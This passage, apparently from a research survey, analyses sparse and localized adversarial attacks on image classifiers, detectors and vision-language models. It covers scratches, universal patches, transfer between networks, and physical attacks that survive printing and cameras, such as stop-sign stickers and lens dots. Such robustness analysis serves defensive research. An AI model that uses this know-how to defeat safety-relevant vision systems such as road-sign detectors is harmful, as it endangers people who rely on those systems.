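Scratches are also easier to search for because they have fewer settings. Three scratches take 27 numbers to describe, whereas 400 scattered pixels take 2,000. Giulivi and colleagues emphasise how few queries the scratches need, with a median of 27 compared with 438 for the patch. That comparison favours the scratches, because their median covers only successful attacks. The figures taken from Croce and colleagues seem to count each failure as 10,000 queries, since one of the patch attacks has a median of exactly 10,000 and a success rate of 40.6%.

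Scratches also worked when every changed pixel had to lie on the traffic sign in a photograph. Three scratches fooled a ResNet-50 every time, and a 20 by 20 patch under the same limit fooled it on 97.5% of images. Giulivi and colleagues altered only the image files, not real signs. They also changed the caption that a Microsoft online service gave to a picture of a plane, but they tried this on only one picture.

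Thin lines are more vulnerable than blocks to a median filter, which replaces each colour value with the middle value among the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window. A straight scratch fills only three of the nine, so the middle value comes from an untouched pixel. Inside a 20 by 20 patch, the attacker controls all nine. Filtering restored the correct class for 77.1% of the images on which scratches had fooled the classifier, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.7 percentage points. Giulivi and colleagues did not test scratches designed to survive the filter, such as thicker ones.

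### Attacks that pay for each group

Some group-sparse attacks have no fixed budget. They add a penalty for changing groups to the quantity they try to reduce, so the attacker minimises

L(x + δ) + λ Σᵢ ‖δ_Gᵢ‖₂,

where λ sets the price of a change and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the change within a group. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018), which introduced an attack called StrAttack, uses a penalty of this kind, with groups formed by sliding a small window across the image.

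Suppose each group has two pixels and the attacker wants to change two pixels by 1. If both are in the same group, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they are in different groups, it is 2. The penalty therefore encourages the attacker to keep changes together. It also falls when a change becomes fainter, so it does not simply count groups.

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* adds a penalty λ for every group that contains any change, however small. Because the groups do not overlap, each step of the calculation can be solved separately for each group, by checking whether the benefit of changing it outweighs the penalty. The attack also limits how far any colour value may move, to keep the change faint as well as sparse.

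Kazemi and colleagues write the change as a grid of numbers and use its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the grid's singular values. These values measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up the grid. If every row is a multiple of the same row, there is only one pattern. The nuclear norm therefore favours changes with a simple structure, even if they cover many pixels, as stripes across the whole image do.

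*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) also lists GSE, the group-wise sparse attack of Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, among the methods that encourage sparse changes in this way.

With any of these penalties, the attack determines how many pixels change and how many clusters they form, and these numbers can differ from image to image. Two attacks with different values of λ may also change very different numbers of pixels. A success rate from such an attack is therefore comparable with those in the tables above only if the count of changed pixels is reported with it.

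Researchers have often presented the resulting clusters as a way to understand the classifier. *Structured Adversarial Attack* claims that group structure makes attacks easier to interpret and helps uncover where adversarial examples come from. Eilers and colleagues describe the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* as highlighting features relevant to the class.

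Clusters alone are weak evidence for such claims, because a penalty that rewards grouping will produce them even if the network does not depend on any particular part of the object. A better test would keep the number and size of the clusters fixed, force them off the object, and measure how far the success rate falls. The test would need scattered pixels as a comparison, because they may also work better on the object than beside it.

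The position of the changes also depends on the attack algorithm. Eilers and colleagues attacked the same network with two algorithms under almost identical constraints. In their example images, one algorithm placed its changes mainly on the object and the other spread them more widely. The difference largely disappeared after adversarial training. One should therefore check that a different algorithm puts a cluster in the same place before using it to interpret the network.

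### Sparse and smooth at once

Eilers and colleagues look for a middle ground of another kind, between changes concentrated in a few pixels and changes that vary gently from one pixel to the next. They limit the size of the change by the Lp norm,

‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

and vary p from 1 to 2. Consider moving one colour value by 1 or four values by 0.25 each. With p = 1, both changes have size 1. With p = 2, the second has size 0.5, and with p = 1.4 it has size 0.67. A higher p therefore makes it cheaper to spread the change over more pixels.

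The study covers nine networks, five convolutional and four transformers, and four sets of images. For each combination and each p, Eilers and colleagues chose the limit that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, so the attacks all did equal damage and differed only in form. They used two measures of sparsity to assess how unevenly the change was spread over the pixels, and three measures of smoothness, such as how little blurring altered the change.

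The best balance was usually at p close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, which varied more. To find it, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that made the lowest of them as high as possible. This gives a measure that hardly changes with p as much weight as one that changes a great deal, so a different weighting could move the optimum.

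Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 instead of rising steadily as p fell to 1. Eilers and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm at p = 1. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because they used the same algorithm for every value above 1, on both sides of the peak.

These results do not apply directly to patches and scattered pixels. The two sparsity measures give almost no weight to faint changes, so an attack can count as sparse while altering most of the picture. Against adversarially trained networks, the attacks with p near 1 changed almost every pixel. The study also made all the attacks do equal damage, so it cannot show whether smoother or sparser attacks are more likely to succeed.

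### Splitting one block at a fixed pixel count

Cutting up a 20 by 20 patch gives four 10 by 10 blocks, then 16 blocks of 5 by 5, and finally 400 single pixels. If the attacker may move the pieces freely, no cut can weaken the best attack. The first cut alone raises the number of possible placements from 42,025 to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The experiments suggest that splitting a patch into a few pieces may bring most of the gain, at least on ResNets. With 251 pixels on ResNet-50, Fu and colleagues got most of their gain by allowing four tiles instead of one, although the pixels within a tile did not have to form a block. Giulivi and colleagues raised the success rate from 89.6% with one scratch to 96.6% with two and 97.9% with three, four or five. The limit was 400 pixels throughout, but the average number of pixels changed rose from 187 with one scratch to 332 with three and 373 with five, so some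 of the gain came from extra pixels. By the third scratch, there were also few images left to fool.

The two remaining comparisons cover only part of the range. Nemcovsky and colleagues kept the budget and method the same but started from 4-by-4 blocks. Zhong and Liu compared one patch with two at nearly equal pixel counts on ImageNet-100, using a network trained to resist scattered pixels, and found no real difference.

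None of these studies divides a single block into more and more parts while holding the number of changed pixels, the network and the search effort constant. Such an experiment would also have to account for the search getting harder after each cut. One solution is to start each search from the best result of the previous stage, so that the search with four blocks starts from the best single block. The measured success rate could then never fall as the number of parts grew, and any increase would show how much the extra freedom helps the attacker.

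## Does one perturbation work on other images and models?

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new change for each image, using the network they are meant to fool, but an attacker cannot always do this. Someone who prints a patch does not know what scene it will appear in, and someone who attacks a private classifier may have to prepare the attack on a different network. An attack transfers if it still works on images or networks that were not used to compute it. The two kinds of transfer are separate, because the same patch can succeed almost every time on new images and never on a new network.

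### Training one patch for many photographs

To make a universal patch, the attacker lowers the average loss over many images and positions:

L̄(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ with p pasted at position cᵢ).

Here p is the patch, x₁ to xₙ are training images, and cᵢ is a random position in image i. Croce and colleagues used 200 training images and the targeted loss. At each of 1,000 steps, they pasted the patch at a new random position in every image, averaged the gradients, and moved each colour value by 0.05 in the direction that lowered the average loss. A universal frame's position never changes, so it needs only the average over images.

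Averaging removes changes that help on only one photograph. If raising a colour value lowers the loss by 3 on one image and raises it by 3 on another, the effects cancel. If it lowers the loss by 1 on both, training makes the change. Patches trained without this averaging can be very fragile. For example, a shift of one pixel nearly disabled the patches of Gu and colleagues.

### The same network and a different one

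Croce and colleagues tested their patches on 500 unseen photographs, at 100 random positions in each, and their frames on 5,000 unseen photographs. The table gives the share of the altered images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, averaged over ten target classes.

| Perturbation | Pixels | VGG to VGG | VGG to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
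| 50 × 50 patch | 2,500 (5.0%) | 99.6% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| Frame of width 6 | 5,232 (10.4%) | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The patches worked nearly as well on new images, but they almost always failed on a second network. Adding momentum to the gradient steps did not help, although it had helped faint attacks transfer in earlier work. The test counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the chosen class, so the patches may still have caused other errors on the second network.

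Each perturbation in the table came from a single source network, but an attacker could also average the loss over several networks, as over several images. Brown and colleagues built their original universal patch on surrogate networks, but Croce and colleagues report that it also had a low success rate at about this size, for the one target class tested. In *LaVAN*, Karmon and colleagues optimised their universal patches directly on the network under attack and tested them on unseen images but not on other networks.

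An attacker who can query the target network does not need a source network. Croce and colleagues also trained universal patches and frames by random search, trying each proposal on 30 photographs and keeping it if the total loss fell. The search switched to new photographs and positions after every 10,000 proposals to avoid fitting one batch too closely. A full run of 100,000 proposals took 3 million queries, 60 times the limit for one image-specific targeted patch, but the attacker can reuse the finished patch without further queries.

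These patches had success rates of 70.8% on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet-50, and the frames had rates of 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet-50. Patches and frames of the same size made using gradients had succeeded on at least 94.9% of unseen images, so more effective patterns exist, but the search did not find them.

Success rates also varied widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. With "digital clock" as the target, the query-trained patch succeeded on 97.0% of images on VGG and 92.5% on ResNet-50. With "colobus", a monkey, its success rates were 80.1% on VGG and 0.0% on ResNet-50. With "butcher shop" on ResNet-50, the patch succeeded on 1.0% of images and the frame on 91.6%. A demonstration with one well-chosen class can therefore make universal attacks look much stronger than they usually are.

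### Why a patch can work in any scene

Inside a 50 by 50 patch, a 3 by 3 kernel has 48 × 48 = 2,304 positions where the attacker controls all nine pixels. The kernel's outputs at those positions are the same whatever photograph surrounds the patch. The attacker can build a pattern that the network associates with the target class, and the pattern keeps most of its effect in another photograph.

When the same 2,500 pixels, 5% of the image, are scattered at random, each has on average 0.4 other changed pixels among its eight neighbours, so the kernel combines it mostly with original pixels from the photograph. A white dot that creates a misleading edge against dark fur may therefore do nothing against a bright sky. Image-specific attacks exploit such details by choosing the pixels that matter most in one picture.

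This explanation is plausible, but universal frames show that a compact pattern is not necessary. A frame 6 pixels wide has no room for a large shape, and a network's later layers combine wider regions, most of which also include part of the photograph. The frames still succeeded on more than 99% of unseen images. Their fixed position and larger pixel count may have made up for their shape.

The results prove that universal scattered-pixel attacks exist at these budgets. Each frame is also a permitted scattered change with k = 5,232, and it sets the same pixels to the same colours in every photograph. The patch gives a similar result with k = 2,500, because at least one fixed position must work as well as the average over all positions. It is still unknown how few scattered pixels would be enough if every image had to share them.

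Sharing one perturbation across images probably weakens a scattered-pixel attack more than a patch attack, since the main advantage of scattered pixels is the freedom to choose different positions for each image. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) gives some indirect support. It describes HardPatch, which changes several small patches in an image to attack models that answer questions about pictures. When all images had to share the same patches, the attack needed more queries and more patches, which the paper attributes to sensitive regions being in different places in different images. However, HardPatch chose the shared patches by their average effect on the whole test set, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on new images.

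### Scattered pixels on another network

Scattered-pixel attacks are reputed to transfer poorly between networks. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this happens because the usual search method follows one network's gradients on one image too closely. The researchers instead trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the attack. It takes a photograph and outputs a colour change for every pixel and a mask that selects which pixels to change. The training rewards wrong classifications by the source network and penalises the number of selected pixels.

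The final mask must contain only 0s and 1s, but rounding it blocks the gradient. During training, the generator therefore rounds each entry with probability one half and learns only through the unrounded entries. Without this step, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 63.8% to 29.1%.

The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks that He and colleagues computed on Inception-v3 and then tried on three other networks. The attacks could change colours by any amount. The percentages of pixels are for images of 299 by 299 pixels, and all but the first are averages over images.

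| Attack | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.56% (about 500) | 56.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| GreedyFool | 0.67% (about 600) | 100% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| Generator fitted to one image | 0.47% (about 420) | 87.1% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 23.3% |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 0.46% (about 410) | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |

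Training on many images made the attack weaker on the source network and stronger on the others, as expected if averaging removes changes that depend on one network and one picture. But training on many images accounts for only part of the gain, because the generator did about twice as well as PGD0 on ResNet-50 even when fitted to a single image. Something about how it constructs a change also helps.

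The attack's success also depends on which network is the source and which is the target. When ResNet-50 was the source, the generator still fooled VGG-16 on 86.0% of images, but it fooled Inception-v3 on only 25.9%, slightly below GreedyFool's rate. VGG-16 may have been fooled so often partly because any strong disturbance confuses it. He and colleagues could have tested this by changing the same number of pixels to random colours, but they compared their attack only with other attacks.

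The scattered changes are not universal, because the trained generator changes different pixels in different ways for each new photograph. It takes 6 milliseconds per image and works without access to the target network.

Scattered pixels mostly failed to transfer when the attacker wanted a particular class. With "vulture" as the target, at most 0.4% of images transferred to any of the three networks. With "bubble", 3.7% to 10.4% did. So targeted patches and targeted scattered pixels both transfer badly. Much of the gap between the 63.8% for untargeted scattered pixels and the 0.0% for targeted patches may come from the attacker's goal, so it doesn't show that scattered pixels transfer far better than patches.

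On smaller images, Zhong and Liu tested whether attacks that change 20 pixels, 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, transfer between a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18. Sparse-RS succeeded on 28.4% of images in one direction and 37.4% in the other, and the two versions of Sparse-PGD succeeded on between 40.0% and 56.7%. But the same table reports that Sparse-RS succeeded on only 33.0% of images against the ResNet-18 used to compute the attack, although in the paper's main experiment it fooled a standard ResNet-18 on every test image. Zhong and Liu do not explain the difference, so the table is weak evidence about how much an attack's success rate falls when it is used on another model.

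### Many faint pixels and newer networks

Some transferable "sparse" attacks change thousands of pixels. When He and colleagues limited each colour change to 10 out of 255, their generator altered 14.5% of the pixels, about 12,900, and fooled ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images. With no limit on the size of each change, altering about 410 pixels had fooled a larger share of images. An attack restricted to small colour changes therefore has to alter many more pixels, and results with and without that restriction are not comparable.

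In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) used the same limit on strength and aimed to change 10% of the pixels, about 5,000 in a 224 by 224 image. Their method adjusts the generator's penalty after each pass through the training images, raising it if the masks select too many pixels and lowering it if they select too few. They prepared the attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on five convolutional networks and five transformers.

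The best attack computed separately for each image succeeded on an average of 20.3% of images against the convolutional networks and 6.9% against the transformers. The best generator succeeded on 42.1% and 13.5%. Similarity to the source network seems to matter, since this generator succeeded on 73.8% of images against a Wide ResNet-50 but only 7.5% against a Swin transformer.

A generator can meet an average pixel budget while exceeding it on difficult images. Song and Jung therefore also counted every attack that changed more than 10% of an image's pixels as a failure. Average success over the ten networks then fell to 15.7% for the best generator, not far above the 13.6% for the best image-specific attack. The original generator of He and colleagues dropped to 6.4%, because more than 60% of its changes were over the limit. This rule rejects even a change that is one pixel too large, but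 unlike an average, it matches the definition of a pixel budget.

Song and Jung's results also show how much a transfer rate can vary between training runs. They used the original generator and perturbed about 10% of pixels. Their transfer rate on VGG-16 was 39.5%, matching the rate He and colleagues obtained, but on DenseNet-161 it was 28.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

### Universal patches on vision-language models

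Perturbations against classifiers lost much more of their effect on a new network than on new images. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for universal patches against models such as LLaVA, which lost more of their effect on pictures from outside the collection they were trained on than on other models. The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Photographs from a different collection are a harder test than unseen photographs from the same one, and vision-language models that share an image encoder may be more alike than VGG and ResNet-50 are.

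How closely models are related also matters in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Universal patches trained on one such network, OpenVLA-7B, transferred to fine-tuned versions of it, where they reduced the robots' success more than any other attack tested. The paper calls transfer to an entirely different model the most challenging case.

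### What a matched test would need

None of these studies compares a universal patch with a universal scattered change of the same size. Croce and colleagues used the same networks, target classes and goal for patches and frames, but the frames had about twice as many pixels, and they did not run a universal test with scattered pixels. Song and Jung, Zhong and Liu, and He and colleagues measured how well scattered pixels transfer but did not compare them with patches. The belief that patches transfer better than scattered pixels is therefore an inference from separate experiments and the argument about self-contained patterns.

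A matched test would train a patch and a scattered attack on the same photographs and source network, with the same goal and 2,500 pixels each. The patch would stay in one position, and the scattered attack would use the same set of pixels for every image. On the training images, the best scattered attack could not do worse than the best patch. It might do worse on unseen images or another network, because an attacker who can choose from more sets of pixels has more ways to overfit the training images. A second test would shift both patterns around the picture at random, to measure how much a patch gains from working in any position.

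## What survives resizing, printing and a camera?

Most of the attacks described so far change the exact numbers that enter the network. An attacker who prints a sticker controls only the printed pattern, which then passes through a lens, a sensor and software before it reaches the classifier. Every stage alters the pattern, and most damage fine detail more than large shapes.

### From the object to the model input

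A printer cannot produce every colour a screen can, and those it does produce are often slightly wrong. The light on the object then brightens, darkens or tints them. The distance to the camera determines how many pixels the object fills, and an oblique angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Poor focus and movement mix light from neighbouring points. Each element of the camera's sensor records the average of the light that reaches it, so two details that fall on the same element become one colour. Software may then compress the picture, crop it and resize it to the network's input size.

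Printing can change an image more than a faint attack does. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered the whole face in digital photographs before turning to their eyeglass frames. An average change of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255 fooled the network every time, but printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, 13 times as much. A localized attack withstands errors of this size better because it can use strong colours, provided that its details are large enough for the camera to capture.

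### A dot and a sticker from twice as far away

Suppose a square sign 30 cm wide fills 60 by 60 pixels of the network's input, so each pixel covers 5 mm of the sign. A square dot 5 mm wide then changes only one pixel if it lines up with the pixel grid. If the dot is centered on the corner where four pixels meet, each of them receives a quarter of the change.

From twice as far away, each pixel covers 10 mm. The dot fills a quarter of a pixel, and the other three quarters show the surface around it. If the surface has a brightness of 0.2 and the dot a brightness of 1, the pixel's brightness is

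¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.4.

The dot now raises the pixel by 0.2 instead of 0.8, so it has lost three quarters of its contrast. In general, a dot of width w keeps at most (w/s)² of its contrast when one pixel covers a larger square of width s.

A 10 cm sticker on the same sign shrinks from 20 by 20 pixels to 10 by 10. If the sticker is made of four squares of different colours, each square still fills 5 by 5 pixels and keeps its full colour, except for some mixing at the edges.

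| Width of the sign in the input | One pixel covers | Contrast left in a 5 mm dot | Size of a 10 cm sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 5 mm | 100% | 20 × 20 pixels |
| 30 pixels | 10 mm | 25% | 10 × 10 pixels |
| 15 pixels | 20 mm | 6% | 5 × 5 pixels |

Four hundred such dots have the same total area as the sticker. Scattered at random over the sign, they change 400 of its 3,600 pixels at the shorter distance. At twice the distance they touch about 340 of its 900 pixels, but most of those contain only one dot and change by a quarter of the original amount. The attacker computed a strong change to a few pixels, but the image now contains a mostly weak change to more than a third of them.

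Software can crop the sign out of a photograph taken at any distance and enlarge it to fill the network's input. But enlarging does not bring back a dot that the sensor averaged with its surroundings.

### One altered pixel in an uploaded photo

An attacker who uploads an image file avoids printing and the camera, but usually not resizing. Suppose the photo is 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, and a service shrinks it to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of 10 by 10. Turning one black pixel white in the upload raises one input pixel by a hundredth of the full range, or about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. To turn that input pixel white, the attacker has to change all 100 pixels in the block. A scattered-pixel attack on 50 input pixels therefore becomes an attack with 50 tiny patches, each lined up with the resizing grid, which together cover 5,000 pixels of the upload, still only 0.1% of the picture.

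Some resizing software uses a simpler method than averaging and keeps one pixel from each block of 100, discarding the rest. If an attacker knows which pixels it keeps and changes 50 of them, all 50 changes will reach the network, whereas a pixel chosen at random has a 1% chance of doing so. Enlarging a small picture helps the attacker, because one pixel of a 32 by 32 image can become a 7 by 7 block in a 224 by 224 input.

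Compression also removes isolated pixels more readily than blocks. JPEG divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Changing a single pixel by 255 affects all 64 patterns, typically by 255/8, or about 32. At medium quality the steps for the finest patterns are around 100, so on a plain background those parts of the change round to zero. If the attacker changes the whole square by 255, the change goes entirely into the square's average, with a strength of 8 × 255 = 2,040, and rounding barely affects it. At high quality the steps are much smaller, so more of the single-pixel change survives.

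These calculations give the size of the remaining change, but not whether it still fools the network. A weakened attack may still work on a picture that the classifier only barely got right. The closest measured comparison is the median filter that undid most of the scratch attacks, because it also removes details only a pixel wide.

Botocan and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the image after resizing, so that different resizing routines would not affect their comparison of networks. They acknowledge that an attacker who alters the original photograph needs less information, but they consider their setting realistic because companies often release models through interfaces that take images of a fixed size and return a probability for each class.

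This argument holds if the interface passes the submitted pixels to the network unchanged. An attacker could also try to avoid resizing by uploading a file that already has the right dimensions, but this fails if the service recompresses every upload or, as is common, enlarges each picture slightly before cropping the centre. To set exact input pixels on such a service, an attacker needs access to the system between the resizing software and the network, which few people who can upload a photo have.

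### Optimising over many views

Attackers can prepare for some of these losses by simulating them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for the pattern p with the lowest average loss over many views:

min over p of E[L(t(p))].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. The method is the same as for training a universal patch, except that the attacker averages over simulated views instead of photographs and positions.

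The attacker has to decide how much variation to simulate. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) varied brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 20%. It also rotated the pattern by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to 5% of the picture's width and height, scaled it to between 80% and 120% of its size, and blurred it by varying amounts.

Averaging over viewing distances favours large areas of one colour. When the camera is close, each cell of the pattern fills its own pixel, and the gradient may push one cell's brightness up and its neighbour's down. From twice as far away, four neighbouring cells with brightness a, b, c and d share one pixel with the value (a + b + c + d)/4, so the gradient pushes all four in the same direction by the same amount. The attacker therefore gains nothing at that distance from making the cells different. Close views can favour different cells, but a small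 camera movement changes which parts of the pattern share a pixel, so the effects of these views on fine detail tend to cancel.

Simulated views can miss physical effects. Eykholt and colleagues therefore combined them with real photographs of road signs, taken at various distances and angles and in different light. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, which they adapted from Sharif's group. If R is the set of colours in the pattern and P the set of printable colours, the penalty is

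NPS = Σ_{c in R} Π_{q in P} |c − q|.

The product is zero whenever c is a printable colour, because one of its factors is zero. Suppose a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.2 and 0.8. A pattern colour of 0.8 would have no penalty, 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and pure white would have a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The attack would move the pattern's colours towards the two printable greys unless another colour lowered the classifier's loss by more than its penalty.

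For the eyeglasses, Sharif's group used a smoothness penalty as well, known as total variation:

TV(δ) = Σ √((δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

The penalty compares each pixel's change with the changes of the pixels below it and to its right. An isolated grey pixel that changes by 1 adds about 3.4 to the total, so 400 of them add about 1,370. A uniform 20 by 20 block with the same change adds only about 79, because the changes differ only along its border. An attacker whose objective includes this penalty has a strong reason to give up scattered pixels even when the constraint permits them.

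### Trials with printed attacks

The eyeglass frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 face image, or 3,300 pixels. In digital tests on three networks, they prevented recognition every time and made the networks identify the wearer as a chosen person in at least 91% of attempts. In the physical trial, three of the researchers wore printed frames and posed for 30 to 50 photographs per session, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows. The pattern had to tolerate only small movements, and the optimisation simulated shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to four degrees. Sharif and colleagues report that the worn frames allowed both evasion and impersonation. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) describes a later method and claims that its frames are more robust and less conspicuous.

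Eykholt and colleagues ran a harder test on road signs. They put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Their classifier for American signs labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. Stickers made for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, produced the chosen speed limit label in 12 of 15. They also filmed the signs with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack produced the chosen label in 84.8% of those frames with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second.

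Distance did little to weaken these stickers. Another version, shaped like graffiti, produced the target label in 10 of 15 photographs, and all five failures were at 10 feet or less. The most oblique angles also occurred only at short range, so angle may explain some of these failures. Stickers on smaller objects weakened more with distance, as expected. With a sticker on a microwave, the Inception-v3 classifier's confidence in "phone" fell from 78% at 2 feet to 31% at 20 feet. A sticker meant to get a coffee mug classified as "cash machine" failed on 4 of 14 views, and all four failures were at 24 inches or further.

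The road-sign results also depended on careful cropping. The researchers cropped each sign by hand to match the pictures used to compute the attack. When they cropped more loosely, the targeted rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images. A car has to find the sign automatically first, using an object detector, a network that locates and names objects. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites tests in which the stickers did not fool detectors, but Eykholt's group reported that an improved version did.

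A small printed copy of Brown and colleagues' universal patch, placed beside an object, could make a classifier label the object a toaster. This showed that such a patch can survive printing, but it gives little idea of how often one would. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) argue that most physical trials use too few objects to support statistical conclusions, and that their results are hard to compare because the printers, angles and lighting differ.

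A patch split into separate pieces can also survive printing and filming. An attack by He, Ma and colleagues could change 12% of the picture in many separate parts, each large enough to cut out and paste on. They printed two pictures of street signs, attached the pieces and filmed the results from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, in varied light and from angles of up to 30 degrees. Without an attack, the classifier was right on all 1,000 sampled frames. With the separate pieces it was right on none, and with a single block of the same total area it was right on 16%.

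The thousand frames come from only two signs, so they are not a thousand independent trials. The single block came from *IAP*, which also tries to keep its patches inconspicuous, so a more visible block might have done better. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the pieces of a physical attack do not have to touch, as long as they are large enough for the camera to record.

### Dots on a camera lens

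In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) tried something closer to a scattered attack. They printed small dots on transparent film and put it over the camera's lens. Every image from the camera then has the same marks in the same places, so the attacker does not need to touch the object.

A lens cannot focus on something so close to it, and each opaque dot appears in the picture as a blurred, translucent spot. Li and colleagues model the altered pixel as

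x′ = (1 − α) x + α γ, with α = α_max · exp(−(D²/r²)^β),

where γ is the dot's colour, D the distance from the spot's centre, r its effective radius and β the sharpness of its edge. With α_max = 0.3, a black pixel under the centre of a white spot would rise only to 0.3. Instead of choosing these values freely, the researchers printed 50 dots, photographed scenes with and without them, and fitted the model to the photographs. After that the attacker could choose only the dots' positions and one of ten colours for each. The search tried 2,025 positions in every colour, one dot at a time, and then refined the positions with gradients.

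Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made its spot in the picture more transparent but no smaller. A dot with a printed radius of 0.025 inches, about 0.6 mm, made a spot with a radius of 40 pixels in the image. If this refers to the network's 224 by 224 input, as the paper's other settings suggest, one spot covers about 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the picture. Although an attack with six dots is scattered, it changes far more pixels than the patches in most of the earlier comparisons, and it changes each one only partly.

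With the printed stickers, ResNet-50 still chose the attacker's target class in 52% of video frames on average, and the correct class in 27%. The researchers had filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through the stickers, in five videos of 1,000 frames each. The best sticker turned the street sign into a "guitar pick" in 605 frames, which ordinary errors from changing angles are unlikely to explain. In digital tests on many different photographs, six simulated dots produced the target class only 31% to 36% of the time. Each video showed a single object, so the higher rate in the videos does not mean that printing helped.

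The digital tests also show that the attack succeeds less often when it is limited to what a lens permits. The success rate for turning keyboards into computer mice rose from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten, but Li and colleagues used six on the real camera to keep the spots inconspicuous. When they removed the physical limits and allowed any size, opacity and colour, another targeted attack succeeded on 83% of images.

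Other attacks change the light instead of the object. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes projected patterns, shadows, colour film in front of the lens and flickering light that people cannot see. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) adds translucent lens stickers that look like raindrops. *Invisible Mask* (2018) uses infrared light on the attacker's face, and reports finding, in over 70% of cases, a pattern that such lights could produce. Shadows, films and lens stickers all change broad areas, so they are poor substitutes for an attack on a few exact pixels.

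A faulty sensor element could in principle alter a single recorded pixel. But a camera that records 1,080 rows has about 23 pixels for every pixel of a 224 by 224 input, so if the software averages them, one faulty pixel contributes only about 4% of the final value. The attacker would also need to choose which elements fail and what colour they record.

### A patch on 14,651 road signs

Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to test patches on far more objects than anyone could cover with real stickers. It contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. The researchers estimated each sign's perspective and lighting, which a program applies to any digital patch it draws on the sign.

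The lighting step replaces each patch colour P with αP + β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, white becomes 0.6 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch loses half its contrast. To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the photographs with their simulations.

They then attacked three object detectors with full knowledge of each network, using one patch for each type of sign. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabeled.

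| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The smallest patch, which would cover about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign, added only 11 to 18 percentage points. Only the two large patches, which would cover well over a third of such a sign, made detectors fail on at least half of the signs.

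Simpler simulations made the same kind of attack look much stronger. In a version of the benchmark with signs grouped by shape and size, the 10-inch patch succeeded on 39.2% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had originally detected, compared with 73.1% on artificial signs pasted into photographs. (The paper's text gives the patch's increase in error rate on the grouped signs as 8 to 12 points, but its table shows 23 to 32.) Leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, while perspective mattered less. Much of the apparent strength of earlier digital patches may therefore have come from colours brighter than a real sign would show.

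REAP does not establish how strong the best patch could be. The attacker computed each patch from only five photographs and had to use the same patch on every sign of a given type. Adding random colour changes and noise during the optimisation made almost no difference, but a better search or more photographs might. In other respects the test favoured the attacker, who knew the detector's weights and whose patches were not degraded by printing.

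### Four cars on a car park roof

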